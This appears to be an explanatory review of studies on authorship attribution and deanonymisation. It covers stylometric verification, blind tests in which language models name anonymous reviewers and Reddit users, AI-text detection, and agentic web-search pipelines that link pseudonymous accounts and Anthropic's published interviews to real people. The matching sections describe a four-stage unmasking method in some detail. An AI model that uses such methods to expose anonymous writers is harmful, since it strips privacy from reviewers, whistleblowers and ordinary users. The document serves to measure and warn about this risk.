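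LambdaG's raw totals are far too extreme, as Mosteller and Wallace's odds were. On a common measure of error for likelihood ratios, a perfect system scores 0 and one that provides no information scores 1. The raw totals had errors between 1.6 and 18. The researchers then used pairs with known answers to fit a formula that converts the totals into more realistic odds, which reduced the errors to between 0.25 and 0.89.

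LambdaG was compared with seven older methods on 10,904 pairs of texts from twelve collections. It was the most accurate on seven collections and second on four. When both systems saw only masked text, without content words, it beat LUAR on all twelve. When LUAR could use the full text, LambdaG was still ahead on eight, though on some of these, such as chat logs (95.5% against 95.2%), the difference is too small to be meaningful. LUAR was well ahead on news articles, with 81% against 71%, but it dropped to 58% there without content words, so it may have been recognising the topics each reporter usually covers.

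The comparison shows that a simple model of grammar, built from a suspect's writing and some texts by other people, can do as well as a neural network trained on a very large number of Reddit comments. It is weaker evidence about neural methods in general, because the network had at most 1,776 pairs from each collection to adapt to, the researchers were testing their own method against other people's, and all the texts were in English. They also left out large language models that can compare two texts directly. The two texts in each pair came from the same genre, so LambdaG wasn't tested on cases such as comparing a threatening letter with a suspect's emails.

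The ranking also depended on the collection. On the question-and-answer posts, a simple classifier based on differences in hundreds of counted features was right 94% of the time, compared with 87% for LambdaG. The same classifier scored 51% on restaurant and hotel reviews.

LambdaG was also more accurate on longer texts, at least within one genre. Its accuracy was 77% on hotel and restaurant reviews of about 150 words and 92% on Amazon product reviews of about 870 words. But genre could matter more than length. Accuracy was 95.5% on chat logs of about 750 words and 78% on scientific papers, where the disputed passages averaged about 2,500 words.

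### Whether style is mostly register

One explanation for that last result is that people write more freely in chat, while scientific prose makes everyone sound similar. Some linguists, including Jack Grieve in 2023, go further and argue that much of what stylometry measures is register, the kind of language that suits a particular purpose.

The argument is that the rates of function words depend on what a text is for. A writer telling a story needs *he*, *she* and *had*. One explaining how something works uses a lot of nouns, and so needs *the* and *of*. One arguing with the reader needs *you*, *if* and *not*. A program could therefore easily tell the storytelling columnist in the earlier example from the arguing one, even if the two would write very similar prose when given the same job. On this view, stylometry works because people tend to keep choosing the same register, and it should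 fail when they switch. It should also struggle to separate two people who write for the same purpose.

The fall from 20% to 12% when Narayanan and colleagues moved from one blog to two fits this view, and so do the 2022 PAN results and the low scores on news and scientific papers.

Nini and colleagues have a different explanation. They think people store often-repeated sequences of words as single units and produce them without thinking, much as they sign their names. One academic habitually writes "it is known that" and another "it is well established that". Since no two people have read and written exactly the same things, each person's stock of units should be unique. In support, they point to a test in which LambdaG judged pairs of chat logs using academic papers as its reference texts. This mismatch should have ruined its accuracy, which fell only from 95.5% to about 70%.

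I don't think this settles the matter, because both texts in each pair were still chat logs, and a person who always chats in the same register would also have matched. The eight Dutch students are better evidence for individual habits, because they all wrote on the same fixed topics and a program still chose correctly between two of them 88% of the time. But one student may have treated a topic as a story and another as an argument. Register and habit probably both contribute, and a benchmark where everyone writes in only one genre can't separate them.

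### Large language models as judges

A large language model can compare texts without special training, but it can read only a limited number at a time. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026) work around this limit with a knockout competition. Their program first uses an embedding to select the 2,000 texts most similar to the anonymous one. It divides these into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two likeliest matches from each group. The winners go into new groups, so 2,000 texts become 400, then 80, then 16. The program runs the whole competition five times with different random groups and ranks the texts by how often and how far they advanced. On blog posts, replacing the knockout with a single round reduced the share of successful searches from 94% to 68%.

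The main test used anonymous reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that received between 27,000 and 76,000 reviews a year from 2023 to 2025. Nine reviewers supplied 25 test cases and checked whether the results included other reviews they had written. At least one appeared in the top five results in 28% of cases and in the top 20 in 44%, compared with 0.13% for 20 random picks. With only 25 cases, the true figure for the top 20 could plausibly be from about 27% to 63%. Reviewers tend to get papers from their own field, so shared subject matter probably made their reviews easier to match, especially in the first cut, where the embedding measures similarity of meaning. The method only links reviews to each other, so an attacker would still need another way to find the reviewer's name.

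Results on older collections look much better. Among 15,000 posts by 1,500 bloggers, the top 20 results included another post by the same person 94% of the time. Among 8,700 emails by 174 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, they included another email by the same person 88% of the time. These searches were easier because any of a blogger's nine other posts, or an employee's 49 other emails, counted as a success. Twenty random picks would succeed about 1% of the time with the blogs and 11% with the emails.

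SALA, the system by a different pair of researchers, Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang, which gives GPT-4.1 measurements of style along with the text, did worse on news articles. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Half of the test articles were by the targeted reporters and half by others. With 500 known articles by each target, the F1 score was 0.83 for one target and 0.36 for ten. Accuracy on the first guess fell just as clearly when the tournament method had to choose among five authors instead of two:

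| Method and genre | Number of authors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, blog posts | 2, then 5 | 95%, then 75% |
| Tournament, Enron emails | 2, then 5 | 85%, then 80% |
| Tournament, research papers | 2, then 5 | 93%, then 60% |
| SALA, news articles | 1, then 3, then 10 | F1 of 0.83, then 0.60, then 0.36 |

SALA also needed a lot of known writing. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when it had ten articles by a single target instead of 500. Without a list of targets, it had to find candidates in its database first, and its top guess was then right for 7.8% of articles, or 12.5% when the true author was among the candidates it found. Some of its measurements, such as the number of different words or punctuation marks, grow with the length of an article, so they may partly reflect how much space an editor gives a reporter.

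In October 2026 Habib and colleagues published a smaller test of methods that need no training on the candidates. They used 30 posts by ten bloggers and one known sample from each blogger, with an average length of 456 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best of three small open language models was right 43% of the time when given the samples, and 33% when given only short descriptions of each blogger's style. Comparing LISA's scores for named traits gave 37%. Shortlisting the two closest bloggers and comparing them again on selected traits raised this to 57%.

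That last figure is probably too high. The second comparison picked the right blogger every time the shortlist included them, which was in exactly 57% of cases, but the researchers had chosen its settings by trying several on the same 30 posts. The choice of bloggers also mattered, as the same model with the same instructions scored 43%, 23% and 40% on three different groups of ten. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes another study in which a larger model was right about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs, with ten authors and one sample from each.

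### What changes outside the benchmark

Lermen and colleagues note that the difficulty of a search depends on the number of candidates and on the probability that the person is among them. In most attribution benchmarks, the true author is always among the candidates. If the tournament method were given a review by someone who never wrote another, it would still return 20 results, and its published scores give an investigator no way to recognise such a case.

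Verification benchmarks include non-matching pairs, but far too many of the pairs match. LambdaG was right about 91% of the Enron pairs, but it wrongly matched three of the 48 pairs by different people, or 6%. At that rate, the company with 10,000 employees in the earlier example would get more than 600 wrong names for its anonymous letter. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the benchmark is too small to show by how much. Even a method that made no mistakes on 48 non-matching pairs could easily have a false positive rate of several per cent.

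Researchers also choose authors who left plenty of writing, usually in one genre and in English. Mikros cites a study in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English. Other languages are getting more attention. *AbjadAuthorID* (2026), for example, is a contest on literary texts in Arabic, Urdu and Kurdish, but it also uses a closed set of candidates. An investigator can't choose the evidence this way, and may have only a two-line threat to compare with a suspect's work emails.

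The people in the older collections weren't trying to disguise their style for a test, and they wrote long before chatbots could edit their drafts. The blog posts date from 2004, and both the posts and the Enron emails have been public for about two decades. A large language model may therefore have seen them in training, so some of its apparent skill at comparing styles could be recall.

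## Blind tests: naming the author of a single unsigned text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, 125 words of an unpublished political column and asked who had written them. According to SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), the model named Piper almost immediately, although she had logged out and the chat didn't use saved preferences or memory. Earlier models had usually given "flattering wrong answers" in such tests. Other writers then tried the same test. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from a shorter excerpt of a eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also recognised a passage from a 2019 book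 by one of Semafor's own journalists, but couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

These tests can't show how often a model succeeds, because they involve a few people, mostly established journalists, and someone whom Claude fails to recognise has less reason to write about it. The book passage is weak evidence because the model may have seen the book in training. A chat program can also give the model details of the user's account. Desai and colleagues noticed this in an early run, when Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person.

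Their study, in a version dated 1 December 2026, measures this ability on 18,677 texts. The model received only the text and instructions each time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The systems of Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, relied on web search or a pool of accounts.

### Texts that no model could have memorised

The largest set consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One co-author of the study had access to them as a former program co-chair of the conference. Only this co-author ran experiments on the reviews, with approval from a university ethics board, and sent the AI companies only the text. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't rerun the test.

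Four co-authors and two PhD students contributed another 398 private reviews. The remaining texts are public and appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 short stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments.

Later stages of training can include material from after a model's official knowledge cutoff, so Desai and colleagues consider a text completely safe from memorisation only if it appeared after the model's release. All the public texts meet that standard for Opus 5.5, but none do for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Memorisation is still unlikely, because that model's official cutoff is June 2026.

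The researchers deleted bylines, affiliations and reviewers' names but left citations in the text, including self-citations. They dropped Reddit comments that contained the writer's username or linked to a personal page, and kept only comments of at least 200 words. The results are therefore weak evidence about the short comments that make up much of Reddit.

The model was instructed to give a list of observations, an explanation, a name and a confidence between 0 and 1, and to give its best answer even when unsure. For papers, an answer counted as correct if it named any co-author, which makes papers easier than the other texts. For the ICML reviews, the scoring allowed abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Exact matching would have lowered Fable 5.2's score from 55.5% to 50.2%.

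### How often the models were right

The table gives the percentage of texts whose author each model named correctly, including texts that an AI probably wrote. Argon is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Sol is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six people (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
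| Research papers (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 scored highest on every kind of text and nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on Reddit, although Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, since raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely changed its results in a separate Reddit test.

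The ICML figure is the strongest result because it covers many reviewers whose names were never public. The first version of the study had only the six contributors' private reviews, a limitation that Weinberg (2026) quoted in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*. Fable 5.2 then scored almost the same on the much larger ICML set. Six people are too few to generalise from, and results varied widely between them. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior on 66% of their standard reviews and the other four on 23%.

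Fable 5.2 also identified the reviewer in 78% of signed reviews for Nature Portfolio journals, compared with 21% of signed reviews overall. The sample had only 90 Nature Portfolio reviews, and their writers are often prominent. Researchers can check a guess only if the reviewer agreed to be named, and Weinberg notes that academics who give up anonymity are typically senior and secure. The 78% therefore probably overstates the risk of identification for an ordinary anonymous reviewer at the same journals.

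The low overall score for signed reviews has a different cause. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 as written by AI. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, but for 39% of the rest. The ICML reviews date from before chatbots were in common use, so a model would probably name fewer reviewers at a conference held today, though those who write their own reviews could still be identified. The 39% also depends on which reviews Pangram labelled as AI-written, and one of the study's co-authors works for Pangram Labs.

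A correct answer on Reddit is a username, which links a text to an account but does not necessarily reveal a person. The risk is to someone who has a well-used main account and posts something sensitive from a throwaway one. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that its accuracy was higher in the programming forum because AI companies may train on more text from such forums to improve their models' coding.

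An investigator trying to unmask a reviewer often has a list of possible names. As the first section reported, giving Fable 5.2 ICML's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so a model choosing only from it could have reached at most 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found there. Piper, whom Weinberg quotes, argues that anonymous peer review won't survive because few people could plausibly have reviewed any one paper. The ICML result supports this, since an author who knows the subfield could probably write a much shorter list than ICML's.

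Desai and colleagues didn't test people. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested both people and language models on a related task, choosing a paper's author from a list of experts in closely related work. Human researchers were right 11% of the time and language models 42%. A commenter on Weinberg's article objects that philosophers can often tell who wrote a paper from its topic and style, so blind review already depends partly on reviewers choosing not to find out.

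### Why some writers are exposed and others are not

Accuracy rises steeply with the amount a person has published. Fable 5.2 named the author of 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum in the year to May 2026. This rose to 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and comments there, 54% for those with 201 to 500, and 69% for those with more than 500. Accuracy on stories also rose with the writer's number of ratings on Goodreads, a book-rating site. The model named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile there, 50% of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000.

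The likely explanation is training exposure. A model trained on thousands of someone's comments beside their username can associate that name with their habits and interests and then recognise them in a new text. Desai and colleagues can't check this directly because the companies don't release their training data, so they asked each model to rate how well it knew a name or username, from 0 to 3, without showing it any text. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 40 of 71 stories by writers it rated at least 1.5, and one of the other 135.

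One model's ratings also predict which writers another model will identify, so the ratings probably reflect a writer's online visibility more than a quirk of one model. They predicted identification on Reddit better than the number of posts did. These are correlations, though, and famous writers may also have more distinctive styles. Only an experiment that trained models with and without a person's writing could separate the effect of visibility from that of style.

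A writer with a low rating can still be identified. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the writers of 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of those comments came from accounts that it had rated below 1.5. Stevens (2026), who writes online but isn't famous, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude denied knowing anything about the name "Stevens" but reliably produced it when given the writing. A model may fail to recall facts about a name yet still produce that name when given a familiar piece of prose.

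Reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works on a problem before answering, matters most for writers who are slightly familiar to the model. On 442 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 90% of very familiar accounts at every setting. For slightly familiar accounts, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. That group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most there. For unfamiliar accounts, Fable 5.2 scored zero at every setting except the highest, where it reached 8%. More reasoning can therefore expose some people who currently seem safe, but it helps little with writers the model hasn't learned about.

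### Length, citations and topic

Longer texts are easier to attribute, as the story results in the first section showed. Among the six people's private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that a senior reviewer writes for a conference. Only two people wrote all the meta-reviews, so the gap may have causes other than length. The story results could also partly reflect fame if the longest stories are mostly by established authors.

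Self-citation is a much more obvious clue. Of the 1,559 signed journal reviews, 106 (7%) cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the others, so the self-citing reviews produced about a quarter of its correct answers. For research papers, the figures were 72% with self-citations and 42% without. Leaving out self-citations would therefore remove a major clue, but many writers would still be identifiable.

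A model might also name a paper's author by knowing who works on the subject. In the test described earlier, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of 34 papers from topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The difference between the last two results is only eight papers, and the question changed as well as the input, so the test can't show precisely how much the body of a paper adds.

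A larger version of the test used 789 of the journal reviews, leaving out those that Pangram labelled as AI. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when given the review itself. Topic alone does little to identify a reviewer, because far more people could review a paper than wrote it.

The review still contains content as well as style. In one case, a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 correctly named this person, citing the self-description, a specialist's reading of research on income and happiness, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. The first two clues narrowed the field to a few specialists, and the others removed most of those. The study did not test how well the model could identify authors from spelling and syntax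 alone.

Across 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work. It was more often wrong when it discussed the layout of the review form, which is the same for every reviewer. The type of evidence in an explanation can thus help a reader judge an answer, but the truth of the individual claims is a poor guide, because an explanation can accurately describe an expert who didn't write the review. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon use Google Search to check claims from four other sets of explanations, including its own. It found 96% of 5,414 claims correct, although the four models had named the right reviewer only 5% to 49% of the time.

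### When the model names the wrong person

Fable 5.2 named the right person for only 27% of the public texts, but its stated confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. It stated a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its responses, and 87% of those were right. For 1,000 texts, that would mean about 250 names, about 33 of them wrong. Only about 53 of the other 750 responses would name the right person. The following table applies the same cutoff to the other models.

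| Model | Names given with at least 25% confidence, per 1,000 texts | Wrong names among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 250 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 181 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 267 | 127 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 160 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 720 | 667 |

A confidence of 25% is good evidence that Fable 5.2's answer is right, but almost no evidence that DeepSeek's is. Desai and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 rarely makes very confident mistakes, since only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. They conclude that someone can rely on the strongest model's confident answers "and be right almost every time". That is too strong at the 25% cutoff, where about one accusation in eight would be false.

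The 87% also depends on the mix of writers. Many of the people in the study had published a lot, and a company trying to identify who wrote anonymous staff complaints would have a different group. If a tenth as many of the 1,000 writers were recognisable, the number of correct confident names would fall from about 217 to 22. If the model still produced 33 wrong ones, only 40% of its confident names would be correct. The number of wrong names might also change, since the model might be less confident about unfamiliar writing, but the study didn't test such a group.

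Some of the errors come from the instruction to give a best answer even when unsure. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, both with their usual instructions, which include this demand, and with a short, plain question about who wrote the text. On the reviews, the usual instructions produced 442 names, 134 of them right, and the plain question produced 294, 128 of them right. The usual instructions therefore added 148 names but only six correct ones. On Reddit they added 184 names, 24 of them correct. The samples contained unusually many writers whom the model knew well, so the exact shares don't apply elsewhere, but the results do show that pressing the model for a name mostly adds mistakes.

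Repeating the question gives limited help. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times, and its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. Its individual answers varied much more. It gave the same username every time for only 404 comments, of which 310 were correct and 94 were wrong. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that a name is right, but not proof. Disagreement is a strong warning, because the right name never appeared in 690 of the 836 cases where the answers varied.

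The model's familiarity with a writer explains much of this pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author correctly in all five runs for 93% of comments by the users most familiar to it, and for 0.4% of those by users completely unfamiliar to it. A model will rarely name an unknown writer correctly, so if it must give a name, it will usually name someone else. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills describes a case in which a model attributed text by someone in Piper's niche to Piper. If this is common, well-known writers also risk being credited with anonymous texts by people who write like them. Mills gives only one case, and Desai and colleagues don't report how often the wrong names belong to more famous people with similar styles.

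Mills has blogged under that name for years and predicts that Claude couldn't name the author of a month of anonymous daily posts in ten tries. This is a guess about one person, but it fits the low scores for little-known writers. It may soon be wrong, given how much Fable 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5. For writers a model can already identify, Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides its author and that the models seldom refuse to name people. They also found that Opus 5.5 can imitate some of the Reddit users it can identify.

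### Human or AI, and which AI

An investigator now has to check whether a person wrote a text before asking which person it was. Desai and colleagues tested how well AI models can do this on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news and fiction. The models judged the prose and the ideas separately, because a person can write up an AI's ideas and an AI can polish a person's draft. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 94% to 95% on prose and 89% to 90% on ideas. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written, the same share as Pangram 4.1.

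The three models were less accurate on mixed texts. When an AI had written or edited the prose from a person's ideas, they recognised it as AI prose 81% to 83% of the time. That category is very broad, and in one collection the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. There were just 50 examples of the opposite case, human prose based on an AI's ideas, and the models identified the source of the ideas in 62% to 72% of them.

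Accuracy has risen quickly. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both the prose and the ideas correctly 27% of the time. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 59%, and Fable 5.2 reached 91%. The documents came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. To check for this, the researchers tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction.

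The false positive rate matters most to a student suspected of cheating. Carbon wrongly flagged the prose of one of 9,687 older human-written English documents, and Pangram flagged none. The sample excluded non-English texts that might have involved machine translation, so it can't establish the rate for other languages. On 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, the frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% as AI, and DeepSeek flagged 21%. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some flags may be correct. But a 5% false positive rate would mean 500 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays, compared with about one at Carbon's rate on the older documents.

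This part of the study also tests whether a model's explanation matches its reasons. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before chatbots as proof that a text was human. When the researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, its verdicts changed no more than when they ran the same text twice, so the dates had little effect on its answers. DeepSeek did depend on the dates, and changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on ideas.

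Naming the company behind an AI text is easier than naming a person, because there are only a few dozen likely models. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. In its explanations, it associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and" in lists.

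These results, from texts whose authors were all known, show the same weakness with unfamiliar writers. Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it answered Anthropic and 39% when it answered OpenAI, because it credited those two companies with many texts by smaller competitors. It identified 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but attributed nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3 to Claude.

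Lack of familiarity is one explanation, but K3 may also write like Claude. US agencies reported that Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation. To check, the researchers compared the models' writing using a traditional stylometric measure based on 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. The more a smaller company's model resembled Claude rather than GPT on this measure, the more often the AI judges attributed its texts to Claude (correlation 0.85). Many of the wrong answers therefore reflected a real similarity in style.

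## Matching experiments: linking pseudonymous accounts to people

A model relying only on its training data rarely names a writer whom that data doesn't cover. An investigator can get around this by letting the model search the web or a large set of profiles for a person who fits the facts in the text. Facts that each fit many people may together fit only one, such as a beekeeper in Leeds who also repairs church organs.

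Lermen and colleagues published the main study of this approach in February 2026. They based its general design on a 2008 attack in which two researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. That attack needed tables of ratings and dates, whereas a language model can extract comparable facts from ordinary prose.

### The four stages

First, a language model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that could identify them, such as their home town, profession and hobbies. A program then searches for the candidates whose summaries have the most similar embeddings. The embeddings represent meaning rather than style, so two beekeepers from Leeds would have similar ones even if they write very differently.

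A large language model then reasons over the shortlist and picks the best match. The shortlist had 15 candidates in one experiment and 100 in the others. In the final stage, calibration, the system rates its confidence in each match so that the operator can keep only the strongest. In two experiments, a model rated its confidence as a number. In a third, a smaller model compared the proposed matches two at a time, and a program ranked them from the results.

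This order saves money because comparing the embeddings of 89,000 accounts costs very little, while having a strong model read all of them for every search would cost a great deal. The reasoning stage also adds most of the correct matches when mistakes have to be rare. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of people and the full system found 45.1%.

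### Two ways to know the right answer

To score a system that links accounts to people, researchers need to know who owns each account. They don't know this for truly anonymous accounts, so Lermen and colleagues used two substitutes.

One method was to take accounts whose owners had openly linked them to their real identities, and remove whatever led straight to the owner, such as names, usernames and personal web addresses. The researchers kept employers, universities, local businesses, hobbies and the names of colleagues. This test is easier than a real case, partly because these people weren't hiding and partly because someone complaining anonymously about an employer would probably not name their colleagues.

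The other method was to split one person's Reddit history in two and treat the halves as separate accounts. This gives thousands of pairs that are known to match, but the halves are more alike than two real accounts would be, because the person wrote both under one username and had no reason to keep them apart. Someone who opens a second account to ask about a divorce may never use it to mention the hobbies they write about on their main one.

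### Searching the open web

An agent with web search correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and gave the wrong name for 25. It gave no name for 86 others, which leaves one user unaccounted for in the published figures. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

The same agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. Of 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages on a forum about software careers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder because many of its members discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or a project.

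### Anthropic's interviews

The only texts in the study that somebody had really tried to anonymise came from Anthropic. In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, the company published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they use AI at work. The 125 scientists among the people interviewed also described a recent research project, and a reader can trace an unusual project to a published paper.

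Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, was the first to exploit this. Li found 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work in their interviews and had an agent search for it. The agent was very confident about seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the papers. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee was, but some of the six interviewees had described a thesis, which has one author.

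Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile. The remaining nine are 27% of the scientists they tried and 7% of all 125. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, independently confirmed six matches among the scientists. They can't tell whether these are the same people as Li's six, because neither study published names.

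Outsiders can't check any of these figures. Anyone verifying a match starts from the agent's suggestion and looks for agreement, which could make a wrong match look right, since two laboratories working on the same narrow problem may describe it in similar ways. Li's matches agreed on many specific details, so most are probably right, but the researchers acknowledge that "nine out of 11" is their own judgement.

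Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. An agent proposed a named person for 73 of them. For these, they ran the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. Forty-three passed, or 3.4% of all the interviews. The other 30 failed, which shows that a single confident answer can be unstable. A repeated answer can also be wrong, since in the blind tests Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes gave the same wrong username five times in a row.

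Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the interviews came out and suggested withdrawing them. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let it release their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of the scientists criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, so a correct match could hurt them.

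### Interviews with known answers

Because nobody can confirm the real matches, Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives. A language model collected facts from the web pages these people linked to and wrote a fictional interview, without names, with each of them about AI at work. Readers shown a mix of these and real Anthropic interviews did no better than chance at telling them apart.

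The five best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest systems with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names given were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence.

The gap between 47% here and 3.4% in the real interviews is mostly due to who the people were. Many of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, and the facts in their interviews came from web pages that an agent could find. Wen and Li warn against treating their result as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

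### Matching against a fixed pool

When a system uses web search, researchers can't see how much the search engine contributes, so Lermen and colleagues also ran three experiments in which the system had to choose from a fixed set of accounts. The table gives the share of people found. The "older method" is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Test | People sought | Accounts in the pool | Older method, 99% precision | Full system, 90% precision | Full system, 99% precision |
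|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| One Reddit film community to others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit history before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the first test, the older method compared lists of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and companies. It did badly partly because it was designed for ratings, which are far more precise than such lists. The film test is a fairer comparison because both methods used the same films, dates and estimated ratings, and the older method still found almost nobody at high precision.

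The 45.1% figure is imprecise. Elsewhere in the study, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for what seems to be the same test with the same pool. The results probably differ because 99% precision allows very few errors. Finding 45% of 987 people at that precision means about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so a couple of extra errors near the top of the ranking can change the result substantially.

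The three tests differ mainly in how much people revealed. In the film test, the system had only a person's opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had discussed just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3% of these users and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more of the same films. The researchers left out everyone with no film in common, so the share found among all users of those communities would be lower. In the before-and-after test, each half contained at least 100 comments on any subject.

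### Larger pools and rarer matches

A bigger pool makes the search harder because it contains more people who resemble the target. At 90% precision, the full system matched 68% of LinkedIn profiles when the pool had 1,000 Hacker News accounts, 63% when it had 10,000 and 55% when it had 89,000. The share matched by search without reasoning fell much faster, from 48% to 27%.

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowered the share of people the full system found by roughly nine percentage points. If the trend continued, it would find about 45% of people among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. A similar projection for the before-and-after test gives 35% at a million, but it rests on only three pool sizes, and Lermen and colleagues report large margins of error for it. The decline could also steepen, because the reasoning model chooses only from a shortlist and can't find someone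 who was left off it because too many similar people ranked higher.

The chance that a match exists matters even more. In all three tests in the table, everyone sought was in the pool. Most people on LinkedIn have never had a Hacker News account, so a real search would often have no match to find. Lermen and colleagues therefore added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They used the results to estimate, as cited in the first section, that the system would still find about 9% of matchable people if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

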